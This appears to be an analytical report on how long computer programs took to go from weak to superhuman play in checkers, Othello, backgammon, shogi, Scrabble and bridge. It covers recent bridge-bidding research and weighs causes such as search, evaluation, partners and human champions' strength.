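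Researchers took a bridge program already trained by self-play and interrupted 5 per cent of its practice deals. Each time, the program tried combinations of one player's call and the partner's next call, estimated the value of each by simulating how the auction might continue, and learned from the best combination. Against ten separately trained programs, it won by 0.66 IMPs a deal, compared with 0.37 when the search changed only one player's calls.

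Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind first trained a network to predict WBridge5's calls, using a million deals that WBridge5 had played with Standard American, a human bidding system. The network predicted 93.9 per cent of the calls correctly. It then improved through repeated rounds of search and training. The search worked much like GIB's, but repeating the cycle exposed the program's weaknesses and trained it to correct them.

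Kita and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, combined existing methods more simply. A program trained only to copy WBridge5 lost to it by 0.56 IMPs a deal, and one trained only by self-play lost by 0.64. A program trained by copying and then self-play won by 0.88, and one that also practiced against its earlier versions won by 1.24. *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* also combines copying with self-play, and adds search during the auction.

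| Program | How it learned | Deals against WBridge5 | Margin (IMPs a deal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | expert records, then self-play | 64 | +0.25 |
| Gong, Jiang and Tian | self-play alone | 64 | +0.41 |
| Tian and colleagues | self-play with joint search | 1,000 | +0.63 |
| Lockhart and colleagues | copying WBridge5, then search and training | 10,000 | +0.85 |
| *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* | copying, self-play, search during the auction | 10,000 | +0.98 |
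| Kita and colleagues | copying WBridge5, then self-play | 1,000 | +1.24 |

### What a win over WBridge5 proves

Researchers use WBridge5 as the standard opponent because it is free and has won the computer championship six times. They consider a gain of 0.1 IMPs a deal worthwhile, but the early tests were too short to detect a gain that small. By Lockhart and colleagues' figures, an average over 64 deals has a standard error of about 0.6 IMPs. The margins of 0.25 and 0.41 could easily be luck, and Kita and colleagues could not reproduce the 0.41 margin.

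Tian and colleagues report that their program beat WBridge5 by 0.63 IMPs a deal. With the variation they report, a program better by that margin would win a 64-deal match only about three times in four. They put the chance of winning a standard match at 99.8 per cent, but that figure matches the chance that their program is better than WBridge5 by any margin.

The longer tests make it very likely that learned programs bid better than WBridge5 under the test conditions. All these tests covered only the auction and scored the final contract double-dummy. Rong and colleagues compared double-dummy results with about a million deals played by experts. The number of tricks was the same in 55 per cent of the deals and differed by at most one in more than 90 per cent. Double-dummy scoring is therefore a good substitute for expert play, but it slightly favours a program trained on it over WBridge5,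 which bids for real play.

A more serious problem is that WBridge5 had no explanation of the bidding code it was facing. A learned program can gain points by confusing it with unusual bids, which would be illegal in a tournament without an explanation. Lockhart and colleagues argue that this helped their program less because it stayed close to WBridge5's own system. Their program also gained 0.37 IMPs a deal on the roughly one-fifth of deals in which one side never bids, so there was no opposing bidding to confuse. This is good evidence that part of its advantage did not come from confusing WBridge5.

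WBridge5 may also be too weak to serve as a benchmark, as Kita and colleagues suspect. It lost its 2019 semifinal to Micro Bridge by 182 to 140, according to the ACBL (American Contract Bridge League). Tian and colleagues put the gap between a top professional team and an advanced amateur team at about 1.5 IMPs a deal. If WBridge5 bids like an advanced amateur, a program 1.24 IMPs a deal better could still fall short of the professionals.

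### Bidding with a person

Lockhart and colleagues trained one version of their program to partner WBridge5 and another to partner itself. They then measured how much better each version did than WBridge5 when partnering WBridge5, and how well two copies of each version did as a pair.

| Trained to partner | Gain as WBridge5's partner | Margin as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| WBridge5 | +0.48 | +0.56 |
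| Itself | +0.12 | +0.85 |

The version that formed the stronger pair was a worse partner for WBridge5, even though both versions had started from WBridge5's system. A bidding code that began from random bids would probably do much worse with an unfamiliar partner.

The team also tested the more compatible version with a human expert, who was one of the paper's authors. The expert bid each of 32 deals eight times, once from each seat with the new program as partner and once from each seat with WBridge5, without being told which was which. The expert did 0.97 IMPs a deal better with the new program, but the standard error was 0.76, so this could be luck. The expert found that the new program kept to Standard American and differed from WBridge5 in judgement, bidding a little more aggressively when both sides competed.

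Programs that people can play with have developed more slowly than the research results suggest. Lorand Dali released Ben, an open-source program that bids with neural networks, in 2022. According to *Bridge Engine* (Dali, 2022), in mid-2024 Ben could play only one bidding system, assumed that its opponents played the same one, and could neither explain its own bids nor understand explanations of its opponents' bids. A copy of the page from April 2026 lists fewer gaps, but Ben still couldn't understand explanations, so it couldn't use information that its opponents must disclose.

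Dali joined the website Bridge Base Online (BBO) in 2023. BBO (2024) says its version of Ben can explain its bids, and BBO (2026) says Dali now works on GIBBO, the engine behind the site's robot partners. Players have learned to take advantage of such robots. Josh Rosenbluth won a robot tournament with 2,066 players in February 2026. In *Josh Rosenbluth Wins the Spring 2026 NABC Robot Individual*, Jessy (2026) reports that he told the site players need bidding and card-play strategies that work specifically against robots. With these, he could hold his own against world-class players who were far better than him in games with people.

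Recent work with language models has not closed the gap. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* tested bridge programs that language models devised. In one of five runs, the program gave credit for further suit bids without limit. It bid up to grand slams, which need all 13 tricks, and failed to make them, losing more than 5,000 points a deal to WBridge5.

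No program appears to have beaten expert pairs at the full game. In June 2024, Kita and colleagues knew of none that consistently beat top human players, and no such result seems to have appeared since. Some robot events leave out the auction, though they look like tests of the whole game. BBO's *Five unique bridge robots versus human skill* compares robots with strong players in an event where GIB had bid every deal beforehand.

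A proper test would have two copies of a program bid, declare and defend against a human pair, with both sides explaining their agreements and other players playing the same deals. If the program's pair were half an IMP a deal better than the experts, it would take about 500 deals to distinguish that lead from luck.

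## How long did each game take from weak to superhuman play?

AI Impacts appears to be the only group that has published how long any of the six games took to go from weak to superhuman play. AI Impacts (2020) gives one line per task: over 30 years for checkers, around 50 for chess, over 30 for Go and about 20 for StarCraft. It has no figure for backgammon, Othello, shogi, Scrabble or bridge. Lists of AI milestones cover most of those games, but they usually give only the year when programs caught up with the champions, and that year often differs between lists.

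### What the published lists get wrong

AI Impacts estimates that checkers programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, from about 1956 to 1994, and at least 33 years. The minimum implies that programs had passed beginner level by 1961, but the firmest evidence on the AI Impacts page is the 1962 win over Robert Nealey, which gives 32 years. AI Impacts took most of its data from Wikipedia, where it found several discrepancies. The best evidence for the 1956 date is Schaeffer's account, reprinted by the University of Alberta, that the program Samuel showed on television in February 1956 could easily beat novices.

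In a table of game-playing programs in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the future of machine intelligence, Bostrom rates computers superhuman at checkers, backgammon, Othello and Scrabble and equal to the best people at bridge. He leaves out shogi. Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007, with a proof that guarantees only that its program never loses. Bostrom gives the date as 2002 and writes that the program always makes the best possible move. He also mentions the team's 39 trillion endgame positions, which it did not finish computing until 2005.

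Bostrom's entry for bridge, which has programs reaching parity with the best players by 2005, is further off. That October the leading programs played their own world championship in Estoril, Portugal, which Alvin Levy's *The 9th Annual World Computer-Bridge Championship* describes as a contest among six programs held alongside the human one. Because the programs played only each other, the results cannot show parity with people. *Status of AI Game Players* (2004), a set of MIT teaching slides, had already placed GIB among the top players in the world, perhaps because it came twelfth in the 1998 Par Contest, which tested only card play. In about 2017 The Spectator's bridge columnist still thought that programs were close to world-class level but had not reached it.

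Small errors also pass from one list to another. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* calls Nealey a checkers master, as the press did in the 1960s, and dates his loss to 1963 instead of 1962. A 2016 TIME list names BKG as the first program to defeat a human at a board game, in 1979, 17 years after Nealey's loss. The Chinook project's own timeline, from the University of Alberta, gives 7 million positions for the databases of up to four pieces but only 2.5 million for the six-piece databases, which must be larger. The second figure should presumably be in billions.

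None of these errors would change a crossing time by much. The larger problem is that the lists use the date of a famous match, whether or not the match showed who was better. TIME's account of machines "mastering" board games starts with BKG's win over Luigi Villa, although it also reports that BKG's creator attributed the win to luck. Some lists give 2006 for Scrabble because Quackle beat David Boys three games to two that year.

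### The dates and the crossing times

The table gives a range where the evidence allows more than one date. Few people measured how well the earliest programs played, so the beginner range usually runs from the first program to the first good sign that programs had passed beginner level. The superhuman range runs from the earliest year with a reasonable case for superhuman play to the year when little doubt remained.

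A game's shortest possible crossing time runs from the latest date for beginner play to the earliest date for superhuman play, and its longest runs from the earliest beginner date to the latest superhuman date.

| Game | First program | Beginner | Expert | First win over a champion | Superhuman | Crossing time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1951 | 1952–1959 | 1977–1990 | 1992 | 1994–1996 | 35 to 44 |
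| Othello | 1977 | 1977–1980 | 1981–1990 | 1980 | 1990–1997 | 10 to 20 |
| Backgammon | 1974–1977 | 1974–1977 | 1991–1993 | 1979 | 1995–2002 | 18 to 28 |
| Shogi | 1974 | 1974–1989 | 2005–2008 | 2017 | 2016–2017 | 27 to 43 |
| Scrabble | 1977 | 1977–1983 | 1986–1998 | 1998 | 1995–2002 | 12 to 25 |
| Bridge | 1958 | 1958–1998 | not shown for the full game | none in the full game | not by October 2026 | more than 28 |

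The checkers range starts in 1952, when Samuel's program first ran, because nobody has credited Strachey's 1951 program with beginner-level play. Shogi programs matched the top professionals in about 2015, so 2016 is the first year they could have been reliably stronger.

For Scrabble, the estimated date range for superhuman play starts in the mid-1990s, when Maven could first simulate the next few turns during a game. Brian Sheppard claimed that Maven passed the human champions after a day of training, which would move the date to the late 1980s and shorten the time from weak to superhuman play to well under ten years. But in Science News (1997), Matthew Ginsberg, a bridge programmer who had gathered the leading programs for seven games at a conference that summer, said that no computer had been close to championship level in any of them ten years earlier. Ginsberg may not have known Maven's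 early record, but it consisted of one tournament and some casual games, which is too little to support Sheppard's date.

The range for Scrabble ends in 2002, the year Bostrom gives, rather than 2006, because Quackle's 3–2 win in 2006 is weaker evidence of superhuman play than the analysis of Maven's 1998 match with Adam Logan. By 2002 Sheppard had also corrected the programming errors found in that analysis.

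For bridge, we know only a minimum time, which runs from 1998 at the latest. Most programs then played slightly below the average club player, so they had already passed the beginner level, probably long before. No program is known to have beaten expert pairs at the whole game since. The program NooK won a match in 2022, but the match left out the bidding.

Programs did not always reach the milestones in the same order. Othello and backgammon programs beat a champion years before they could be called experts, while shogi programs were already ahead of humans when one beat the Meijin. The first win over a champion is therefore a poor substitute for the date when programs became superhuman. It came before superhuman play by 16 to 23 years in backgammon, 10 to 17 in Othello, and two to four in checkers. Using that win as the endpoint for every game would make the time from weak to superhuman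 play appear to be three years or less in Othello and five years or less in backgammon.

### One row worked through

The answer depends heavily on which dates are chosen. Backgammon, for example, has two starting years and three finishing years that are commonly used or easy to argue for.

| Start | End in 1993 | End in 1998 | End in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 19 years | 24 years | 28 years |
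| 1979 | 14 years | 19 years | 23 years |

Hans Berliner turned to backgammon in 1974. How well the first BKG played is unknown, so 1974 is the earliest possible date for beginner play and probably a little early. The count should start no later than 1977, because BKG was already an intermediate player by then. Starting with the 1979 Villa match, the first event most people have heard of, would leave out BKG's early improvement.

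1993 is too early a date for superhuman backgammon, because TD-Gammon was still too close to the top players to count as reliably stronger. The range of plausible dates can start in 1995, with the improved version.

The best single date for superhuman backgammon is 1998, when TD-Gammon played Malcolm Davis, but the evidence is a program's grading of the moves. Anyone who finds that evidence too weak could choose a later date based on the commercial programs that followed, and some lists put it as late as 2002. Opinion changed slowly, and in 2004 the MIT slides still described TD-Gammon as playing near the level of the strongest grandmasters, not above it.

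Combining every start date with every end date gives a range of 14 to 28 years, so two people using the same history could report crossing times that differ by a factor of two without an arithmetic error. Excluding the 1979 start and the 1993 end leaves 18 to 28 years. Then using only the best single end date, 1998, narrows the range to 21 to 24 years.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Missing early ratings are the largest source of uncertainty in these estimates. Chess programs have had ratings for decades, but nobody rated the first checkers, shogi or bridge programs against ordinary players. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* had the same problem with poker. The missing ratings account for seven of the nine years of uncertainty in checkers and 15 of the 16 in shogi, where programs reached beginner level sometime between the first program and the end of the 1980s. They are also why the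 lower bound for bridge is only 28 years. If bridge programs had passed beginner level by 1980, the time from beginner to superhuman play would already be more than 46 years.

The end dates are less reliable because programs played few matches against champions. Othello's is the least reliable, since no world champion played a full match against a strong program until 1997. The shogi association's restrictions could have had the same effect on shogi's end date, but they probably moved it by only a year or so.

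In checkers the champions did play against computers, but most of the games were draws. A program that won 10 per cent of its games against the champion, lost 5 per cent and drew the rest would need about 240 games for its lead to reach two standard errors, or six matches as long as the 1992 one. Chinook and Marion Tinsley played 67 games in all, so the date for superhuman play in checkers depends partly on Chinook's results against other players, who were weaker than Tinsley.

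Luck also makes it hard to date superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble. No match between a person and a program was long enough to settle either game, so the dates are based on programs' grading of the players' decisions. The answer is either the mid-1990s or several years later, depending on how much the reader trusts one program to grade another.

The last difficulty in measuring these times is that the strength of the best human players changed. Backgammon experts changed their opening play after 1992 because of TD-Gammon's rollouts, and shogi professionals began copying programs' moves before any program had beaten the Meijin. Programs therefore had to overtake players who had learned from programs, which lengthened the time to superhuman play by an unknown amount. In checkers, the human standard fell when Tinsley, the best player, died in 1995.

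The evidence is best for Othello. Before the 1997 match, Michael Buro tested the older program BILL against versions of Logistello. In five-minute games on a fast PC, BILL searched eight or nine plies but was only about as strong as Logistello searching three. Buro considered that level mediocre by the human standards of the day, although BILL's programmers had thought their program might be the best player in the world.

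He offered two explanations. Human players might have improved a great deal in ten years, or the programmers might have overestimated BILL. If the first is right, BILL may have matched the champions of about 1990, but they were weaker than those of 1997, so a program that had just passed them would soon have had to pass stronger players. If the second is right, programs passed the champions later. Either way, programs more likely became superhuman in the mid-1990s than in 1990, and the rise from weak play more likely took about 15 to 20 years than ten.

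### Which figures can be compared

The ranges are wide, but some do not overlap. Othello took at most 20 years and checkers at least 35, so programs went from weak to superhuman much faster in Othello. This is the safest comparison in the table because both games have reasonable evidence for their start and end dates. Backgammon took at most 28 years, so it was also faster than checkers.

Of the six games, shogi has the clearest date for reaching superhuman play, because the Meijin lost both games of a serious match to a program, but one of the least certain starting dates. Shogi programs took more than a quarter of a century, longer than Othello programs, but the dates are too uncertain to say whether they took longer than checkers programs. The shortest estimate for shogi is only two years longer than the longest for Scrabble, so revising a single date could close that gap.

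The Scrabble estimate is the least reliable of the five completed rows. Its start date depends on guesses about programs that knew a small part of the dictionary, and much of the evidence for its end date comes from the programmer's own account. Othello, Scrabble and backgammon cannot be ranked by how long they took, because all three ranges include 18 to 20 years.

Comparisons with games outside the six also depend on where each count starts and stops. Chess took around 50 years by the AI Impacts count, which uses nearly the same start and finish. That is longer than the longest estimate for any of the five finished games. The StarCraft figure stops at high professional level, short of superhuman play. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years for limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, but it counts from above-average play, and counting from a beginner would give a longer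 time. For image classification, the same project's dates imply four years from beginner to superhuman, where beginner means about twice the human error rate. AI Impacts gets three years by counting from an untrained person to a trained one.

Only a minimum time can be given for bridge, and it will keep growing until a program beats the experts at the whole game. At 28 years, it already equals the longest estimate for backgammon and exceeds those for Othello and Scrabble.

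## Why did some games take longer than others?

The size of a game explains little about how long programs took to master it. Othello and Scrabble both have far more positions than checkers, but programs went from weak to superhuman play in them much faster. Programs also mastered backgammon faster than checkers, although the two games are about the same size. In 1980 Berliner judged backgammon roughly as complex as checkers or bridge, yet programs have still not mastered bridge.

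### Choices per turn and deep search

The more choices a player has each turn, the more positions a computer must examine to look ahead. According to *Frequently asked questions about the match*, the Othello program Logistello and the chess computer Deep Blue both looked about 13 plies ahead in 1997, not counting extra depth on some lines. Deep Blue examined over 1,200 times as many positions a second to reach that depth, mainly because a chess player has about 35 choices a turn and an Othello player about 10. IBM spent eight years on Deep Blue, with several people working full-time, and designed special chips for it.

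In games without luck or hidden information, the order in which programs passed the champions fits the number of choices a player has each turn. Programs passed them by 1997 in checkers and Othello, which have 10 choices or fewer, between 1997 and 2006 in chess, and in 2016 or 2017 in shogi, which has about 92. But the number of choices doesn't fit how long programs took to go from weak to superhuman play. Checkers has the fewest choices of the six games, but it took the longest of the five in which programs have become superhuman. Scrabble players have more than 700 legal moves on average, yet Scrabble was one of the fastest.

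Searching further ahead also improves play less and less as the search gets deeper. *Reviving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues, 1991) attributed Chinook's strength largely to brute force, with endgame databases making up for much of its weak knowledge. After the 1992 title match, *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993) argued from anecdotal evidence that deeper search in checkers was close to no longer being worth the extra computation. For the 1994 match, the team had twice as many processors, each five times as fast. This tenfold increase in computing power added two plies to Chinook's minimum search depth.

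In Othello and checkers, the advantage of searching deeper than an opponent shrank as both programs searched further ahead, but in chess it seemed not to. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) describes earlier experiments in which a chess program that searched one ply deeper than its opponent scored about 80 per cent of the points, even at greater depths. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, compared the three games and called the chess results misleading, because they came from properties of chess and of chess programs.

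In backgammon, BKG did essentially no searching and moved almost instantly, and TD-Gammon became superhuman while looking only about three plies ahead. Whether deep search helps in a game therefore affects which method works, but it does not predict how long programmers take to find it.

### Smooth and abrupt games

Dice smooth out the value of a backgammon position, which Tesauro thought made the game easier to learn. In checkers, moving one piece by one square can change a position's value by a whole checker, because it can create or remove a two-for-one, in which a player gives up a checker and then captures two with a double jump. When Chinook's team examined the positions that the program misjudged most badly, about half involved this trick.

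To recognise a two-for-one in checkers, a program has to look at 28 of the 32 playing squares. Chinook's team worked out eight million cases in advance and stored the answers in one megabyte of memory. Together with two simpler patterns, this cut the program's major errors by about 75 per cent.

Tesauro expected chess and Go to be hard to learn for a similar reason. He guessed that a simple weighted sum, which could outplay human beginners at backgammon, would play much worse than a beginner at chess or Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it. Shogi has the same difficulty, which is why Bonanza needed so many weights.

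Of the games in which computers have become superhuman, checkers and shogi took the longest, and both are less smooth than backgammon and Scrabble. Othello doesn't fit this pattern. It has no dice and one move can flip 18 discs, yet it was probably the fastest. This may be because Logistello learned to predict the final margin in discs, which carries more information than a win or loss. But bridge deals also end with a graded score, and computers are not yet superhuman at bridge. By 2001, researchers had promising results in checkers and chess with the temporal-difference method that had worked in backgammon, so a lack of smoothness is not a permanent barrier.

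### Hidden cards and partners

Hidden information alone was not enough to hold programs back. Scrabble players can't see each other's tiles, but programs did not take especially long to master the game. Maven could largely ignore the opponent's tiles because they are mostly a matter of luck. Programs have also beaten professionals at poker and a leading player at Stratego, which both depend heavily on hidden information.

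The need for a partner is a better explanation for bridge. GIB and later NooK reached expert level or better as declarer, who needs no help from a partner. But nobody has shown a program that bids as well as expert pairs, and bidding depends on partners understanding each other.

Comparing bidding with declarer play in bridge avoids most of the differences between games, such as their age and the number of people working on them. But the declarer also sees 26 cards while a bidder sees only 13, so hidden cards may explain some of the gap. None of the other five games has partners, so the comparison can't be repeated with any of them.

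### Who built the winning programs?

| Program | Main author | From start to superhuman play | What the author borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook | Jonathan Schaeffer, with four main colleagues | 1989–1996 (7 years) | an opening library from a commercial program |
| Logistello | Michael Buro | 1991–1997 (6 years) | the idea of pattern tables from IAGO and BILL |
| TD-Gammon | Gerald Tesauro | 1987–1998 (11 years) | Richard Sutton's learning method, a doubling formula from the 1970s |
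| Maven | Brian Sheppard | 1986–1998 (12 years) | a printed word list, Ron Tiekert's idea of playing positions out |
| Bonanza and its successors | Kunihito Hoki, then others | 2005–2017 (12 years) | about 50,000 professional games |

The winning projects took 6 to 12 years, counting TD-Gammon from Tesauro's first backgammon networks. The full crossing from weak to superhuman play varied much more, from 10 to 44 years. Much of the difference between games therefore comes from the time before the winning project began. The comparison somewhat favors the winning projects, because each started with better computers and more published ideas than earlier programmers had.

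Checkers lost the most time to neglect. Between Samuel's second paper in 1967 and the start of Chinook in 1989, the Duke program was the only notable effort. Without those 22 years, checkers programs would have taken 13 to 22 years to go from weak to superhuman play, close to Othello's 10 to 20. But neglect explains only part of the gap. Chinook's databases filled two gigabytes in 1992, and no university group in the 1970s could have used a program with databases that large.

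None of these projects appears to have published a budget. The backgammon program BKG has the best record of labour. Berliner counted 30 months of one person's work up to BKG 8.0, eight more up to BKG 9.7 and another five for the version that beat Luigi Villa. He put the total at almost four years. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the work. Five colleagues wrote special-purpose code, and Paul Magriel, a former world champion, supplied tables for doubling. Berliner was little more than a beginner at backgammon when he started.

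Chinook relied on more outside help. Canada's science funding agency once refused to fund checkers research but later contributed a grant. A Dutch agency supported Schaeffer for six months in Maastricht. The computer maker Silicon Graphics sponsored both title matches against Tinsley, and Chinook ran on one of its 16-processor machines in 1994. Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, gave the team access to computers for the 1995 title defence.

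Buro wrote Logistello himself, and it beat the world champion on just an ordinary PC. The prize was $4,000, compared with $1.1 million for Deep Blue's match against Kasparov the same year.

One capable programmer with a salary and a few computers could reach the top in most of these games. In bridge, money and staff have not been enough. GIB's 7,400 bidding rules came from a commercial program, Meadowlark Bridge. Researchers at Facebook and DeepMind later trained bidding networks with far greater resources, and their programs beat WBridge5. But neither company appears to have followed up with a long campaign against expert pairs, as IBM did against grandmasters in chess.

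### Faster machines or better methods?

Some methods were impractical on early computers. The computer Samuel used in 1963 could do about 15 million additions a minute. TD-Gammon 3.0 had about 50,000 weights and trained on nearly 1.5 million games. With 55 plies a game and 20 plays to score on each, the training required about 80 trillion multiplications to score about 1.6 billion positions. Samuel's computer would have needed about ten years to do this, even if it could multiply as fast as it added.

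Once computers were fast enough, a better method could be worth years of hardware progress. Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, measured how much his Othello program Logistello improved in 1997 when he fitted all its pattern weights together. The gain was equivalent to searching about two plies deeper in full search, or running on a computer about ten times as fast. If computers double in speed every 18 to 24 months, faster hardware alone would have taken five to seven years to produce the same gain.

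The Othello tournaments support the same conclusion. *Tournament Results* gives a rough speed for each entrant's machine, with an early-1990s PC counting as 1. At Paderborn in 1995, Logistello won all 13 games on a machine rated 6, while Keyano scored eight points on an eight-processor machine rated 56. Bugs scored nine on the same type of machine as Logistello. Eight processors are less useful than one that is eight times as fast, but even allowing for that, Keyano had the more powerful machine.

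Two years later, Logistello had the faster machine but scored slightly lower than Hannibal. In a 1997 online tournament, Hannibal scored 11 out of 12 on a machine rated 9, and Logistello scored 10½ on one rated 23. They drew both of their games. The half-point difference does not show which program was better, since Logistello then won all 22 games at the October tournament, but it does show that Hannibal's programmers had made up for a machine less than half as fast.

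In Buro's test, BILL had to search eight or nine plies to match Logistello searching three, which suggests how much methods had improved in under ten years. If searching two more plies takes ten times the computing, searching five or six more takes between 300 and 1,000 times as much. This is a rough estimate, because the computing needed for each ply varies with the program and the depth.

Faster computers did little to improve backgammon programs that used weaker methods. Bill Robertie estimated that the best commercial program before TD-Gammon would lose 0.66 points a game against world-class players, and that most others would lose well over one point. He rated them all below BKG, a program from the 1970s.

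After 30 months of work, Hans Berliner's backgammon program BKG took 56 per cent of the points against the best commercial backgammon machine. Berliner then replaced its evaluation function with a smooth one, and within eight more months an early version of the new program took 78 per cent.

Berliner later emphasised speed instead. In a passage that Buro quotes, he called the growth in computer speed the most important trend in 50 years of AI, because methods that tried many possibilities had replaced attempts to imitate people. *Checkers Is Solved*, by the Chinook team, similarly attributes the high quality of game programs to search that uses little knowledge of the game.

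The dates support Berliner more than the experiments do. Checkers, Othello, backgammon and Scrabble programs all became superhuman between 1990 and 2002, although programs reached beginner level in checkers in the 1950s and in Scrabble perhaps as late as 1983. If all four games needed the computers of the 1990s, the games programmers started on earliest would have taken longest. The first programs appeared earliest in checkers and bridge, which have taken longest or are still unfinished, and latest in Othello and Scrabble, which have the shortest minimum times.

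Methods also improved over those decades, so we can't tell from the dates how much of the progress came from faster hardware and how much from better ideas. The dates do suggest that shogi and bridge, which programs had not mastered by 2002, most need further explanation.

### How strong were the human players?

The climb to superhuman play ends when programs pass the best living player, and some games had much stronger champions than others. Shogi shows this best because its amateurs and professionals are separate groups. Programs beat two amateur champions in 2008 and the Meijin, a professional titleholder, in 2017. Without professionals, programs would probably have passed the best shogi players about nine years sooner, and the climb would have taken 18 to 34 years instead of 27 to 43.

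Othello was only 24 years old when Logistello beat Takeshi Murakami, who worked as an English teacher. According to *About the players*, he took up the game in 1981, came second in the all-Japan championship in 1987, and won both that title and the world championship in 1996. Nobody knows how well people would play Othello if hundreds of them had trained from childhood to become professionals. But programs were improving so quickly that stronger champions might have stayed ahead for only a few more years.

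Backgammon theory was still young in 1980, when Berliner wrote that top players disagreed a great deal about correct moves and that chess, checkers and Go had much larger bodies of undisputed theory. He also found that the answers in an intermediate textbook were quite often wrong. These gaps in human knowledge gave a program with good judgement more room to overtake the experts.

In checkers, Tinsley raised the standard that computers had to meet. Chinook finished second to him at the 1990 US championship, and in 1992 it lost only three of its 60 games against other opponents. Without Tinsley, it might have been the best player in the world by 1990 or 1992, two to six years before the dates given for superhuman play. Even with six years removed, checkers would still have taken longer than Othello, but shogi might not have if it had no professional players.

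### Ranking the causes

The year work began on each game, together with the growth of computing power, seems to best explain the differences among checkers, Othello, backgammon and Scrabble. It accounts for why programs took very different lengths of time to go from weak to superhuman play but became superhuman at around the same date.

The need for a partner comes next. It applies only to bridge, but the gap between computers' card play and their bidding is better evidence than any comparison between two games.

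The third most important factor was how hard it was to judge a position with the methods of the day. Experiments in Othello and backgammon show that better evaluation improved play as much as a large increase in computing power. Shogi's late finish is consistent with the difficulty of scoring its positions and its large number of possible moves. The strength of the human champions mattered slightly less. It probably added about nine years in shogi and a few in checkers, but these estimates depend on guessing what would have happened without particular players.

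Differences in effort mattered mainly when a game was neglected, as checkers was. Once someone was working on a game seriously, the size of the team made little visible difference. The number of positions and hidden information are the weakest explanations, because Scrabble has many positions and hidden information but did not take especially long.

Six games are too few to separate these causes statistically. Only five have a crossing time, and there are more possible causes than games, so some combination of causes would fit almost any set of results. Testing one cause at a time is also unreliable. A cause unrelated to progress has a 1 in 60 chance of putting five games in exactly the right order or exactly the reverse, and with eight such causes, the chance that at least one will do so is about one in eight. The real risk is higher because the ranges for Othello, Scrabble and backgammon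 overlap, so several different orders would count as a match.

Several causes coincided in checkers, which had the earliest start, the longest period of neglect and the most dominant champion, so comparing the six games cannot show how many years each cause added.
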